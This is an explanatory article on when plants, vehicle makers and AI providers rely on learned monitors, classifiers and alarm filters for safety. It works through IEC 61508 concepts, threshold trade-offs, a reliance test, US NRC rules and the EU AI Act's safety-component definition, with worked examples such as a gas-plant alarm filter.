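# Assurance requirements for AI monitors, classifiers and filters in safety-critical systems

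## What monitors, classifiers and filters do in a safety-critical system

In a safety-critical system, monitors, classifiers and filters detect problems or control what passes through them. A monitor watches another system or its surroundings and signals or acts when it detects signs of a problem. A classifier assigns an input to a category, such as "person present" or "hazardous request". A filter lets some alarms, inputs, outputs or actions through and blocks the rest. These categories overlap. For example, a camera that recognises a person and halts a machine is both a classifier and a monitor.

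For decades engineers built monitors, classifiers and filters from switches, relays and written rules. They increasingly use learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Plants, vehicle makers, hospitals and AI companies must determine when they are relying on such a component for safety, and what testing, maintenance and assurance it then needs. Most of the vocabulary for these questions is older than the technology, and much of it comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems.

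### Basic terms

An example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), which publishes the standard, can illustrate nearly all of them. In the example, a pressure vessel could rupture, and a valve should open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the gas under pressure. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, for example one rupture in ten years that kills one person. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces both definitions from the standard. A *safety function* is an action meant to prevent or limit harm, here opening the valve at 2.6 bar. A *safeguard* is whatever carries out that action, here the pressure sensor, controller and valve together. Human responses also count as safeguards. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS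 Process Safety Glossary* includes any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events after something has gone wrong.

A *demand* is an occasion when the safety function is needed, such as the pressure reaching 2.6 bar. AIChE describes it as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". Some safeguards go years without one. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a low-demand system as one that has to act no more than about once a year.

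A *missed detection* is a dangerous event that the component fails to detect, as when the pressure is 2.6 bar but the sensor reads 2.1. A *false alarm* is a harmless event that the component flags as dangerous, as when the valve opens at normal pressure.

False alarms are more than an annoyance. Fowler writes the risk reduction that a safety function actually delivers as

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss − corruption.

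The maximum is the risk reduction the function would achieve if it never failed. Loss is the part of that reduction that disappears when the function fails to operate. Corruption is risk that the function adds by operating at the wrong time or in the wrong way, like a car that brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead and a lorry behind. Even the maximum does not remove all risk, because some dangerous situations are beyond what the function can handle when everything works, and this limit matters a good deal for learned components.

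### Four roles

The most direct role is to perform a safety function, as a camera system does when it stops a robot because a person has entered its work area. The valve on the pressure vessel also does this. HSE calls the conventional version a protective trip, meaning equipment that detects the plant moving beyond its safe operating limits and acts in time to return it to a safe state.

A component may instead supervise another safeguard. Conventional safety systems run automatic diagnostics that detect a failed sensor before it is needed. Learned components need a different kind of supervision, because a neural network can be wrong even when its hardware is working. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check, using as its example software that locates a runway in images taken during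 landing. One type of monitor checks that the aircraft is within the operating conditions the software was designed for. Another checks whether the image resembles the training data. A third examines the network's internal states or outputs for signs that its answer is wrong. All three reject doubtful answers, so something else has to take over when they do.

A filter can also sit between a warning and the person who must act on it. Control rooms need some filtering because a disturbance can set off more alarms than anyone can read. The usual techniques HSE lists are grouping alarms, suppressing a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm sounds, and silencing alarms from equipment that is out of service. HSE also asks for controls to ensure that a suppressed alarm becomes active again when it matters. For example, a gas plant might buy a learned filter to suppress nuisance alarms, which require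 no action. The plant's operators isolate a leak when an alarm reaches them.

A component may also control what another AI system is allowed to output or do. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses hands-off driving, in which the car steers and the driver may release the wheel. Perception software continuously checks lane markings and road geometry, and permits the feature only when its confidence in both is high. If it wrongly approves a road, drivers let go where they still need to steer. Companies that run language models (software that replies to text with text) similarly use classifiers to check both requests and draft answers and block the hazardous ones.

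Abbaspour and colleagues call a wrongly granted permission a false positive because their software detects suitable conditions. If the aim is to detect danger, the same error is a missed detection, because the gate failed to catch an unsuitable road. Anyone comparing error rates between products should first check which event each supplier counts as positive.

### One signal, from sensor to action

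*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a complete chain for a system that warns a distracted aircraft crew that they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign.

A forward-facing camera supplies video, which pre-processing converts into the kind of images the neural network was trained on. Networks of this type generally give each image a *score*, a number that rises with the estimated likelihood that a sign is present, and a cut-off converts the score into a hit or a miss. Post-processing then groups twelve successive results and confirms a sign if at least six are hits. That minimum is the confirmation *threshold*, and the confirmation is the *decision*. The *action* is the alert that a controller then sends to the pilot or, in the full system, the command it sends to the brakes.

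The number twelve comes from how far away the system must detect the sign and how quickly the aircraft can stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction time and about 20 more while braking at the stated rate. Detection has to begin within 85 metres of the sign. That leaves roughly 19 metres, or a little over a second, for the software to produce an answer, and a correct answer after that is in practice a missed detection.

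Pai describes the arrangement as a single channel, in which the loss or malfunction of any element compromises the whole. A component that performs a safety function can therefore fail at every point along the line. Mud covers the lens, images arrive out of order, glare hides the sign from the network, five hits turn up where six were needed, the controller contains a logic error, or the pilot hears the alert and does nothing. (Pai's calculation assumes a healthy camera and uncorrupted data, so an assessor would have to deal with those separately.)

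The other roles sit at different points in this chain. A supervising monitor would sit beside the network. It can fail by passing a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, which takes a working safeguard out of service. An alarm filter would sit between the controller and the pilot. If it holds back a genuine alert, the pilot has no sign that anything happened, even though the camera, the network and the post-processing all worked. A gate would sit in front of the brakes or an automatic taxiing system, and its dangerous error is to permit a movement it should have blocked.

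Even when a monitor's decision is correct, it can lead to the wrong action. Stopping is a sensible default for a taxiing aircraft, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned software, points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

### Why the threshold is a trade

Dangerous and harmless events produce overlapping scores. For example, a faded sign in rain may score lower than a red advertisement in sunshine. Wherever engineers set the cut-off, some real signs will score below it and some harmless objects above it. Lowering the cut-off catches more signs but also mistakes more harmless objects for signs, and raising it does the reverse.

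The confirmation threshold behaves in the same way, and the size of its effect is easy to calculate. Pai requires the network to miss a sign in at most 10% of images, and treats the images as independent. The chance of missing the sign altogether is then the binomial probability of getting fewer than the required number of hits in twelve tries. Pai analyses only missed signs. To show false detections as well, the table below uses an additional assumption, which Pai does not make, that the network also reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none.

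| Hits required out of 12 | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of a false alert when no sign is there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5 in a billion | about 11 in 100 |
| 6 | about 5 in 100,000 | about 5 in 10,000 |
| 9 | about 3 in 100 | about 2 in 10 million |

Pai's target is fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Requiring six hits meets that target comfortably, while requiring nine results in a miss rate more than a hundred times too high.

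A threshold of three hits would cause too many false alerts, even though it looks the safest. An aircraft that taxis for ten minutes passes through about 500 windows of twelve images, nearly all of them with no sign in view. At a threshold of three, the crew would hear more than fifty false alerts in that time and would probably stop listening. At six, the chance of hearing even one is about one in four. Harmless moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones in most safety applications, so even a tiny false alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

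The extreme values are unreliable. Twelve consecutive images of one sign share the same fog and the same dirty lens, so their errors tend to occur together, and the real chance of missing the sign is probably well above 5 in a billion. Even so, moving a threshold still reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better detector or more information.

### Three kinds of failure

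IEC calls failures caused by physical degradation random hardware failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes examples such as dead pixels in a camera and a laser diode losing power in a lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light pulses. These failures happen at unpredictable times but at rates that engineers can measure, and a spare part or a duplicate channel helps.

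A systematic design error, such as a wrong specification, a missing safety function or a software bug, makes the system fail every time the triggering circumstances recur. Adding a duplicate system gives no protection, because both copies contain the same error. IEC cites a study by the British regulator of 34 control-system incidents, which traced 44% to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small, but it suggests that many incidents result from errors made before the equipment is switched on.

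Learned components can also behave inadequately when nothing has broken and nobody has made an identifiable coding mistake. For example, a network may not recognise a pedestrian under certain lighting. Car makers have a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", which cover both gaps in the specification and limits in performance. Possenti and colleagues place fog and rain under this standard, and hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions. They also note that real cases often combine the two.

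Unusual inputs are a common cause of failure. *Distribution shift*, a change in operating conditions that makes inputs differ from those used in training and testing, can degrade a network that performed well on delivery. But Dario and colleagues stress that a model can also fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data, so a check for unusual inputs will not catch every failure.

Whether anyone can attach a probability to such failures is a matter of dispute. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software failures are systematic, and that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. Pai accepts the premise. A network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong. The images, however, arrive with some frequency, so the wrong answers do too:

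probability of failure = sum, over all inputs answered wrongly, of the probability that each input occurs.

This reply seems sound but limited. The number it yields is a property of both the network and its surroundings, so it stops being valid when the mix of inputs changes, even if the software stays the same.

In Fowler's equation, an inadequate network lowers the maximum reduction, which is the amount available when every part works as built. An analyst who studies only breakdowns can therefore get every failure rate right and still overstate how much protection the plant has.

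### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each one can be checked. In the aircraft example, a limit on missed signs per taxi operation becomes a limit on misses per image, and a test on representative images provides the evidence.

Fowler takes a definition of safety assurance from European air-navigation law, which refers to "planned and systematic actions", and adds the need for a compelling argument and a body of evidence, reasoning that most of the confidence comes from the results of those actions. The system's stated use matters as much as the evidence, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence gathered for one configuration or set of tasks may not hold after a material change.

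Installing a filter can be such a change. The gas plant's safety case might cite drills and recorded response times as evidence that operators isolate leaks promptly. Once the learned filter is installed between the leak detectors and the control room, those records show only how operators respond to the alarms the filter passes on.

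## When a component is relied on for safety

The gas plant bought its alarm filter to spare operators from nuisance alarms, and its staff would probably not call it safety equipment. But the filter can now hold back an alarm that would have prompted someone to isolate a leak. Whether the plant relies on the filter for safety depends on the criterion used: what people intend the filter to do, what they claim for it in the safety argument, or what happens if it fails.

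### Purpose, credit and the effect of failure

Purpose is a poor guide to whether safety depends on a component, although it is the easiest criterion to check because a specification or sales brochure usually states it. The alarm filter has no safety purpose but can still defeat a safeguard. There is also equipment that exists only for safety, even though safety does not depend on it. For example, many US sites that hold nuclear material must have alarms that detect an accidental nuclear chain reaction. *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, a June 2026 proposal from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), would lift this requirement wherever a licensee can show that such an accident "is not credible based on the laws of physics". An alarm at one of these sites would still have a safety purpose, but removing it would not make the site less safe.

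Credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety argument attributes to a component. Analysts can credit equipment that its makers never intended for safety. Suppose a warehouse installs a camera to count pallets, and its fire safety case later cites the camera as a way to spot smoke. The warehouse then relies on the camera for safety, whatever purpose the manual states.

The effect of failure matters most for components that nobody has credited with reducing risk. The gas plant's original safety case credits only the leak detectors and the operators, but a failure of the filter can stop the detectors' alarms from reaching the operators.

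A *safety-relied-on component* is one credited in the safety argument, or one whose failure can defeat a credited safeguard. The definition does not depend on the component's purpose, because a supplier can change the stated purpose without changing anything in the plant, and a missed leak does the same harm whatever the supplier intended.

There is a reasonable case for keeping purpose in. A manufacturer cannot design or test for uses it has never heard of, and it seems unfair to hold it responsible for them. But that is an argument about who should carry the duties. The plant still relies on the component, and if the manufacturer is not answerable for that use then the plant has to be. (European product law has a definition of its own, written for manufacturers.)

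### The reliance test

To test whether a plant relies on a component for safety, assessors can check whether the safety argument still holds if the component is absent, and whether it holds if the component is present but makes undetected errors. If the argument fails in either case, the plant relies on the component.

"Absent" means that the component is gone tomorrow and the plant has the staffing, training and habits it has today, not that the plant never installed the component. A control room that has run with filtered alarms for three years may have fewer operators than before, and they may be out of practice at picking the important alarm out of fifty.

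A component is "silently wrong" when it keeps running and shows no sign of a fault but gives wrong answers. The analyst should consider each kind of error separately, because they have different consequences. A monitor can miss a detection, raise a false alarm or answer too late. A filter can hold back a genuine alarm or let through a flood of nuisance alarms.

The analysis needs to consider both the removal of the alarm filter and its failure while in use. If the filter is removed, every alarm reaches the control room again, and the original safety case may well still hold. The safety case no longer holds if the filter stays in place and discards genuine alarms, so an analyst who considered only removal could wrongly conclude that the filter was harmless.

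A component that signals its own failure is easier to tolerate because someone can compensate. But the signal and the compensation then become part of the safety argument and need the same examination as the rest of it.

The obvious objection to this test is that it covers too much. Almost anything in a plant could contribute to an accident under some chain of events, and a rule that covers everything will probably get little attention. But a low failure rate should not exempt a component, because somebody has to demonstrate that rate and then maintain it, which is exactly the work that reliance calls for. In the gas plant, a filter that hid only one genuine alarm in 10,000 would barely alter the risk. That is a reason to be satisfied with the filter, but it still belongs on the list of relied-on components.

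Credibility is the better limit on which failures to analyze. An analyst can leave out a failure that physics or the design makes impossible, such as a chain reaction where there is too little material to sustain one, or a wrong command from a monitor with no connection to the controls. The remaining list may be long, but the duties attached to each failure can differ greatly.

Testing components one at a time can also miss common-cause failures. If two monitors watch for the same leak, the safety argument may still hold if either one fails, but when both run the same trained model, a blind spot in that model makes both fail together. The analyst should therefore assume that components sharing a model, a data source or a sensor fail at the same time.

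### Reliance in US nuclear rules

These ideas are much older than learned software. NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (2000) added them to 10 CFR Part 70, the US regulations for plants that process enriched uranium or plutonium, such as fuel factories. Each plant must carry out an *integrated safety analysis*, a systematic study of its hazards, the accidents they could start, how likely and serious those accidents are, and the controls that prevent or limit them.

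The rule's term for these controls is "items relied on for safety". The current definition, in *§ 70.4 Definitions* of the eCFR (the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations), covers "structures, systems, equipment, components, and activities of personnel that are relied on" to prevent accidents that could exceed the rule's limits, or to mitigate their consequences. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's intent.

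The items can include people's actions. A commenter on the draft of the 2000 rule objected to listing procedures, which change constantly. NRC replied that plants need not list procedures, but that the personnel action itself would typically count as an item. At the gas plant, the item would be the operator's act of isolating the leak.

Under Part 70 of the NRC's regulations, each control "necessary to comply" with the limits "shall be designated as an item relied on for safety", according to an older copy on the ChanRobles legal website. The NRC still treated this as the general rule in its June 2026 proposal. Plants may also designate more items than the minimum they need.

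Items with this label also require upkeep, which the rule calls "management measures". These include maintenance, training, procedures, audits, incident investigations and record-keeping. They are meant to keep the items "available and reliable to perform their function when needed". The eCFR definition of that phrase lists common-cause failures among the factors to consider.

Configuration management, another management measure, covers "modifications (both temporary and permanent) that might impact the ability of items" to perform their functions. If a fuel factory put a learned filter in front of an alarm that its operators must answer, configuration management would probably cover the filter even if nobody had designated it as an item.

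A learned component could still be hard to find in the paperwork. Another commenter on the draft 2000 rule wanted plants to describe whole systems rather than individual components. NRC answered that the text already allowed this, as long as the description was detailed enough to explain what the system does. A plant could therefore describe an "alarm system" accurately without mentioning the trained model inside it.

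NRC's June 2026 proposal would let licensees credit certain structures without designating them as items relied on for safety. This alternative would cover only buildings and other structures whose sole credited function is to stay standing in an earthquake, storm or similar natural event. Licensees currently need an exemption to avoid designating some of these structures. Under the proposal, a licensee would still have to identify the structure in its application, show by analysis that the plant meets the limits, and keep the structure available and reliable, but the reporting duties would be lighter. A structure credited with containing radioactive material would not qualify.

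This seems defensible for a wall, since the plant would still depend on it and the proposal keeps the duties that follow from that. It also shows why an assessor should check what the analysis itself takes credit for, and not only the list of labelled items. The NRC expected to publish the final rule on 18 December 2026, according to *Executive Order 14300* (2026), its slides for a public meeting that July.

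Part 70 reaches a component like the filter only indirectly. A rule for reactors, 10 CFR 54.4, does so openly. It determines which equipment falls within the review when an operator applies to renew a reactor's licence. The text in eCFR's *§ 54.4 Scope* brings in:

- safety-related equipment "relied upon to remain functional during and following design-basis events", meaning the accidents that a plant's design has to withstand. Its functions are to keep the reactor's cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down, and to prevent or limit the release of radiation off the site.
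- "nonsafety-related systems, structures, and components whose failure could prevent satisfactory accomplishment" of any of those functions.
- equipment "relied on in safety analyses or plant evaluations" to show compliance with five specific rules, including those on fire protection and on station blackout, the loss of electrical power.

The word "relied" refers to equipment that an operator credits for safety. The passage on nonsafety-related equipment is a legal form of the effect-of-failure criterion, and it applies even though the equipment keeps its "nonsafety" label. The passage would cover an alarm filter at a reactor if a suppressed alarm could stop operators from shutting the reactor down.

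Being in scope may have little effect, however. The review covers only the ageing of long-lived parts that work without moving or changing state, such as pipes and supports, so it would almost certainly not cover software. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a second 2026 proposal, explains that the review focuses on such parts because they generally lack indicators of performance and condition that staff can easily monitor. A learned component that fails without obvious signs has the same drawback.

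That proposal would let applicants use risk information to choose which parts need an ageing review. NRC adds that they could not drop a part solely because experience suggests that parts of its kind are reliable. The licence renewal changes it describes do not include the scope test in 54.4. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 29 December 2026 as the planned date of the final rule. (A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.65, covers the monitoring of maintenance at reactors.)

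### The gas-alarm calculation

A few assumed numbers show how much a filter can matter. Suppose the gas plant has 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. Each leak sets off one alarm, and operators act on 90% of the alarms they see. The rate of leaks that nobody isolates is then

unisolated leaks per year = leaks per year × (1 − share of genuine alarms shown × share of shown alarms that operators act on).

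Without a filter this gives 0.1 × (1 − 1 × 0.90) = 0.010. The table adds three versions of the filter.

| Situation | Genuine alarms shown | Operators act on | Unisolated leaks per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 90% | 0.010 | 100 years |
| Filter hides 5%, operators respond as before | 95% | 90% | 0.0145 | 69 years |
| Filter hides 5%, operators respond better | 95% | 95% | 0.00975 | 103 years |
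| Filter silently hides every genuine alarm | 0% | – | 0.1 | 10 years |

A filter that hides one genuine alarm in twenty raises the rate of unisolated leaks by 45%, from 10% to 14.5% of all leaks. The relative increase is so large because the operators already handled most leaks before the filter was added.

By reducing nuisance alarms, the filter may also lead operators to take the remaining alarms more seriously. If their response rate rises to 95%, the plant is slightly safer than it was without the filter, at 0.00975 unisolated leaks a year.

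That improvement is fragile. If operators act on 95% of the alarms they see, the plant does better than before only while the filter hides less than about 5.3% of genuine alarms. If the filter hides 5%, operators have to act on at least 94.7% of the alarms they see. The gain disappears if either rate worsens by half a percentage point, and few plants could measure either rate that precisely.

The formula also assumes that the filter and the operators err independently. The rate would stay at 0.010 if the filter hid only alarms that operators would have ignored, and rise to 0.015 if it hid only alarms they would have answered. The true rate depends on which alarms the filter wrongly hides. Both the filter and the operators could plausibly miss faint or unusual signals, but a plant should not assume this without checking.

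Suppose the safety case claims at most 0.010 unisolated leaks a year and still uses the old 90% response. The claim holds without the filter, but an undetected error in the filter can raise the rate to as much as 0.1 a year, ten times the claim. Under the reliance test, the plant therefore relies on the filter not to fail in this way, even though the safety case claims no benefit from it.

Suppose the plant then revises its safety case to use the 95% response. The claim becomes 0.00975, which no longer holds if someone switches the filter off and the response falls back to 90%. The plant now credits the filter as well, even if the safety case never names it, because the claimed number depends on it.

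The difference between 0.010 and 0.00975 unisolated leaks a year is trivial. But a plant becomes more dependent on the filter when it uses the benefit to justify reducing other safeguards. If managers cut the number of operators because the control room is quieter, and the response rate without the filter would now be only 80%, switching the filter off would result in 0.020 unisolated leaks a year, twice the rate before it was installed.

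If there were 0.1 leaks a year and the filter hid 5% of genuine alarms, it would hide one about every 200 years. Years of operation without an incident are therefore very weak evidence that the filter works.

### Hard cases

A monitor might record how quickly a shutdown valve closes without sending alarms or controlling anything. If nobody uses the log, the plant does not rely on the monitor, because removing it or letting it record wrong values would not affect safety. But if an engineer uses the log to justify the valve's closing time in the safety case, or to postpone the valve's overhaul, a wrong log can hide a slow valve for months. The monitor's software is the same in both cases, so an assessor has to find out who reads the log and what they decide from it.

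Predictive maintenance routinely creates this kind of dependence. Suppose a model sets the inspection dates for a safety valve but does not operate it, and the valve develops a hidden fault about once every 50 years. If staff inspect the valve every year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so there is about a 1% chance that the valve will not work when it is needed. If the model wrongly extends the interval to three years, that chance rises to about 3%.

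The plant therefore relies on the model. Part 70 covers this case because maintenance is one of its management measures, and the eCFR definition of "unacceptable performance deficiencies" includes weaknesses in those measures as well as in the items relied on for safety.

A plant can also avoid relying on the model to be right about when an inspection can safely wait. It can keep a fixed limit of one year between inspections and allow the model only to bring them forward. At worst, a wrong answer then causes unnecessary inspections, though these can still cause harm, for example if a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position.

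Last-resort alerts are more contentious. Air traffic control has several, known as *safety nets*. One of them, short-term conflict alert, warns a controller when two aircraft appear likely to come too close. Analysts usually leave safety nets out of the safety calculation, so the rest of the system has to be acceptable without them. On paper, the alert passes the first half of the reliance test, because removing it does not weaken a safety argument that never counted it.

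That reasoning requires controllers to perform as well without the alert as the calculation assumes. Imagine that the safety argument allows them to miss 1 conflict in 1,000. After years of working with a dependable alert they become less watchful and miss 1 in 500, but the alert catches nine out of ten of those. Only 1 conflict in 5,000 gets past both, and the record looks five times better than the claim. When the alert goes out of service for maintenance, the rate becomes 1 in 500, which is twice what the argument allows. (These figures are invented, and real controllers may not relax in this way.)

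Leaving the alert out of the calculation is cautious, as is usually argued, unless the figure for human performance comes from people who had the alert available. In that case, an organisation can either show that its controllers meet the assumed figure without the alert, or accept that it relies on the alert. The second option has a drawback, because heavy duties on every backstop could discourage organisations from installing cheap extra protection. Part 70's provision for designating items beyond the minimum suggests a reasonable middle course, in which an organisation lists the alert and maintains it but claims no credit for it.

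False alarms can also make a system less safe. Suppose a learned monitor stops the main cooling pump of a chemical reactor whenever it detects unusual vibration. A backup pump must then start, which it fails to do once in every 100 attempts. The safety case assumes that the main pump stops 0.1 times a year, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 losses of all cooling a year. If false alarms add 0.4 stops a year, the rate of cooling loss rises to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, five times the original figure.

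The safety argument depends on the backup pump facing only 0.1 demands a year, and the monitor breaks that condition. A strict reading of the definition might still exclude the monitor, because nobody credits it and its errors leave the pump as reliable as before. "Defeat" should therefore include pushing a safeguard outside the conditions for which it is credited. The reliance test covers the monitor without this interpretation, because the safety argument fails when the monitor is silently wrong.

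Some false alarms don't have this effect. If the monitor simply stopped a conveyor belt and no backup had to start, its false alarms would only reduce production, at least until staff got annoyed and disconnected it.

### A decision procedure

A plant that has its safety argument to hand can, in most cases, decide in an afternoon whether it relies on a component for safety. How much testing and upkeep the component then needs depends on its importance. Reactor operators may grade that importance under 10 CFR 50.69, using a process that must also cover functions missing from the plant's risk model.

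1. Trace where the component's output goes, including the people who read it and the decisions they base on it. List every safeguard it can reach, and the figures and evidence that the safety argument uses for each one.
2. Assume that the component is absent tomorrow, with present staffing and habits. If any claim in the safety argument fails, or rests on evidence gathered while the component was working, the plant relies on it.
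3. Assume that the component is running and silently wrong. Try missed detections, false alarms and late answers separately, and disregard how rarely it is supposed to fail. If any of them breaks a claim, the plant relies on it.
4. Repeat both assumptions for any group of components that share a model, a data source or a sensor.
5. If the argument survives everything, write down why, for example "the model can only bring inspections forward". Run the test again when that reason stops being true, when someone finds a new use for the output, or when the plant changes its staffing because of the component.

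## What European product law counts as a safety component

A company that sells a learned component in the European Union must determine whether the EU's AI Act classifies it as "high-risk". That status brings duties such as risk management and documentation, most of which fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

There are two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) of the Act covers products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as lifts, medical devices and cars. Article 6(2) covers a list of uses in Annex III, one of which is critical infrastructure. On either route, the status of a monitor, classifier or filter usually depends on whether it is a "safety component". (Software that is itself a regulated product, such as a diagnostic program sold as a medical device, can be high-risk without being a component of anything.)

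### Purpose, failure and the override

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended this test with effect from 27 July 2026. It keeps both limbs but now defines a safety function as one whose "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property. It also adds three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which deal with what counts as a safety component:

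- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of helping users, improving performance or efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for "AI systems the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

Software that learns which floor a lift should wait on each morning is a convenience, so it doesn't count as a safety component. But if software controls how hard a motorised gate closes, it is a safety component even if it is sold as a convenience, because a gate that closes too hard can crush someone.

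The definition mentions property but the override does not, so a convenience feature might stay excluded if its failure could only damage property, for example by flooding an empty basement.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, give the most detailed reading of the definition so far. They will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

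The draft also predates the amendment's adoption by the European Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, so it quotes the old definition and does not discuss the override. But its description of a safety function is almost identical to the adopted one, and most of its reasoning should still apply. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by October.

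In the draft, the Commission treats supervising another safety system as a safety function. A monitor that checks whether a runway-detection network's outputs are reliable would therefore qualify because of its purpose, even though it doesn't detect runways itself. Detecting that safety-related parts have worn out and need replacing also counts as a safety function.

The Commission interprets failure broadly to include false negatives (missed detections), false positives (false alarms), late answers, loss of availability and drift. Drift would cover a learned filter that loses accuracy through distribution shift. The danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility in the product concerned, but the Commission sets no numerical threshold.

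Endangerment, in the draft, includes preventing a protective response. An alarm filter does exactly that when it withholds a genuine alarm.

The Commission's main example of the failure limb is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that an error could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its errors lead to a cold house or a higher bill. The draft applies the same reasoning to software that times lift doors and software that chooses where a farm machine sprays chemicals.

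### How much the provider decides

The amendment appears to contradict itself. Recital 7, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims, states that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Parliament and Council therefore write that a safety function should be an intended purpose, "which is determined by the provider". On its own, this would let a supplier keep the gas plant's alarm filter outside the Act by calling it operator assistance. The override, however, depends on what happens when the filter fails, whatever the supplier calls it.

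The two are compatible if recital 7 explains only the purpose limb, which is the only limb it discusses in any detail. The provider then decides what its product is for, but not how dangerous the product is when it fails. This reading is probably right, because courts use recitals to interpret a law but a recital cannot cancel an article, and the override would have little effect if the provider's description settled the matter. The Commission's draft similarly uses instructions and sales materials as evidence for the purpose limb, and the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes for the failure limb.

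The provider's description still has some influence on the failure limb, because a component can only malfunction in relation to what it is supposed to do. In the earlier warehouse example, the fire safety case credits a pallet-counting camera with spotting smoke. If the camera misses smoke, the warehouse loses a safeguard, but the camera has arguably not malfunctioned, because it is supposed to count pallets. The legal definition has no equivalent of credit, so on this point it is narrower than the reliance test.

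A supplier could use this by stating that its alarm filter is only for alarms with no safety role. The Commission would not accept this statement if the supplier's examples or marketing promoted the excluded use, and it expects any limits to be clear and consistent across all materials. A supplier that met this standard would have a reasonable case.

A plant might still connect the filter to its leak alarms. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Parliament and Council now require the original provider to help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The plant could then have to meet all the provider's obligations without a right to the information it needs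 to do so.

### Third-party conformity assessment

A safety component of a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product falls under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. This is a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements, and it involves an independent *notified body*.

EU product laws offer manufacturers assessment procedures called modules. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Nearly all the other modules involve a notified body in the design, the production or both. Legislators generally reserve module A for simple products that pose little risk.

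Some laws allow module A only if the manufacturer has applied *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer may choose this option, but the choice does not change the product's risk class, so the product can still be high-risk even though no third party is involved. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* calls this the draft's most significant clarification in practice, and notes that some in industry had hoped for the opposite.

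The amendment supports the draft's position, although that position stretches the ordinary meaning of "required". Recital 20 and the new Article 43(3) let manufacturers keep the module A option for products that contain high-risk AI. This would make little sense if choosing that option removed the high-risk status.

A high-risk component can therefore reach the market without any outside assessor examining it, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

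A component can also be a safety component without being high-risk. Suppose a smart door lock uses machine learning, connects by radio and could trap people inside during a fire. The Commission's draft lists smart locks among the household products that may contain safety components. But the EU's radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess electrical and physical safety themselves, even if they don't apply harmonised standards. If a notified body has to examine the lock only because of possible radio interference, that examination doesn't make it high-risk either, because the new Article 6(1c) disregards assessments required solely for risks other than health and safety. Unless another listed law applies, the lock is not high-risk.

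### Vehicles, aircraft, trains and machinery

The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. High-risk status brings few duties directly from the Act for products covered by Section B, which lists laws on sectors with their own approval systems, including road vehicles, civil aviation and rail.

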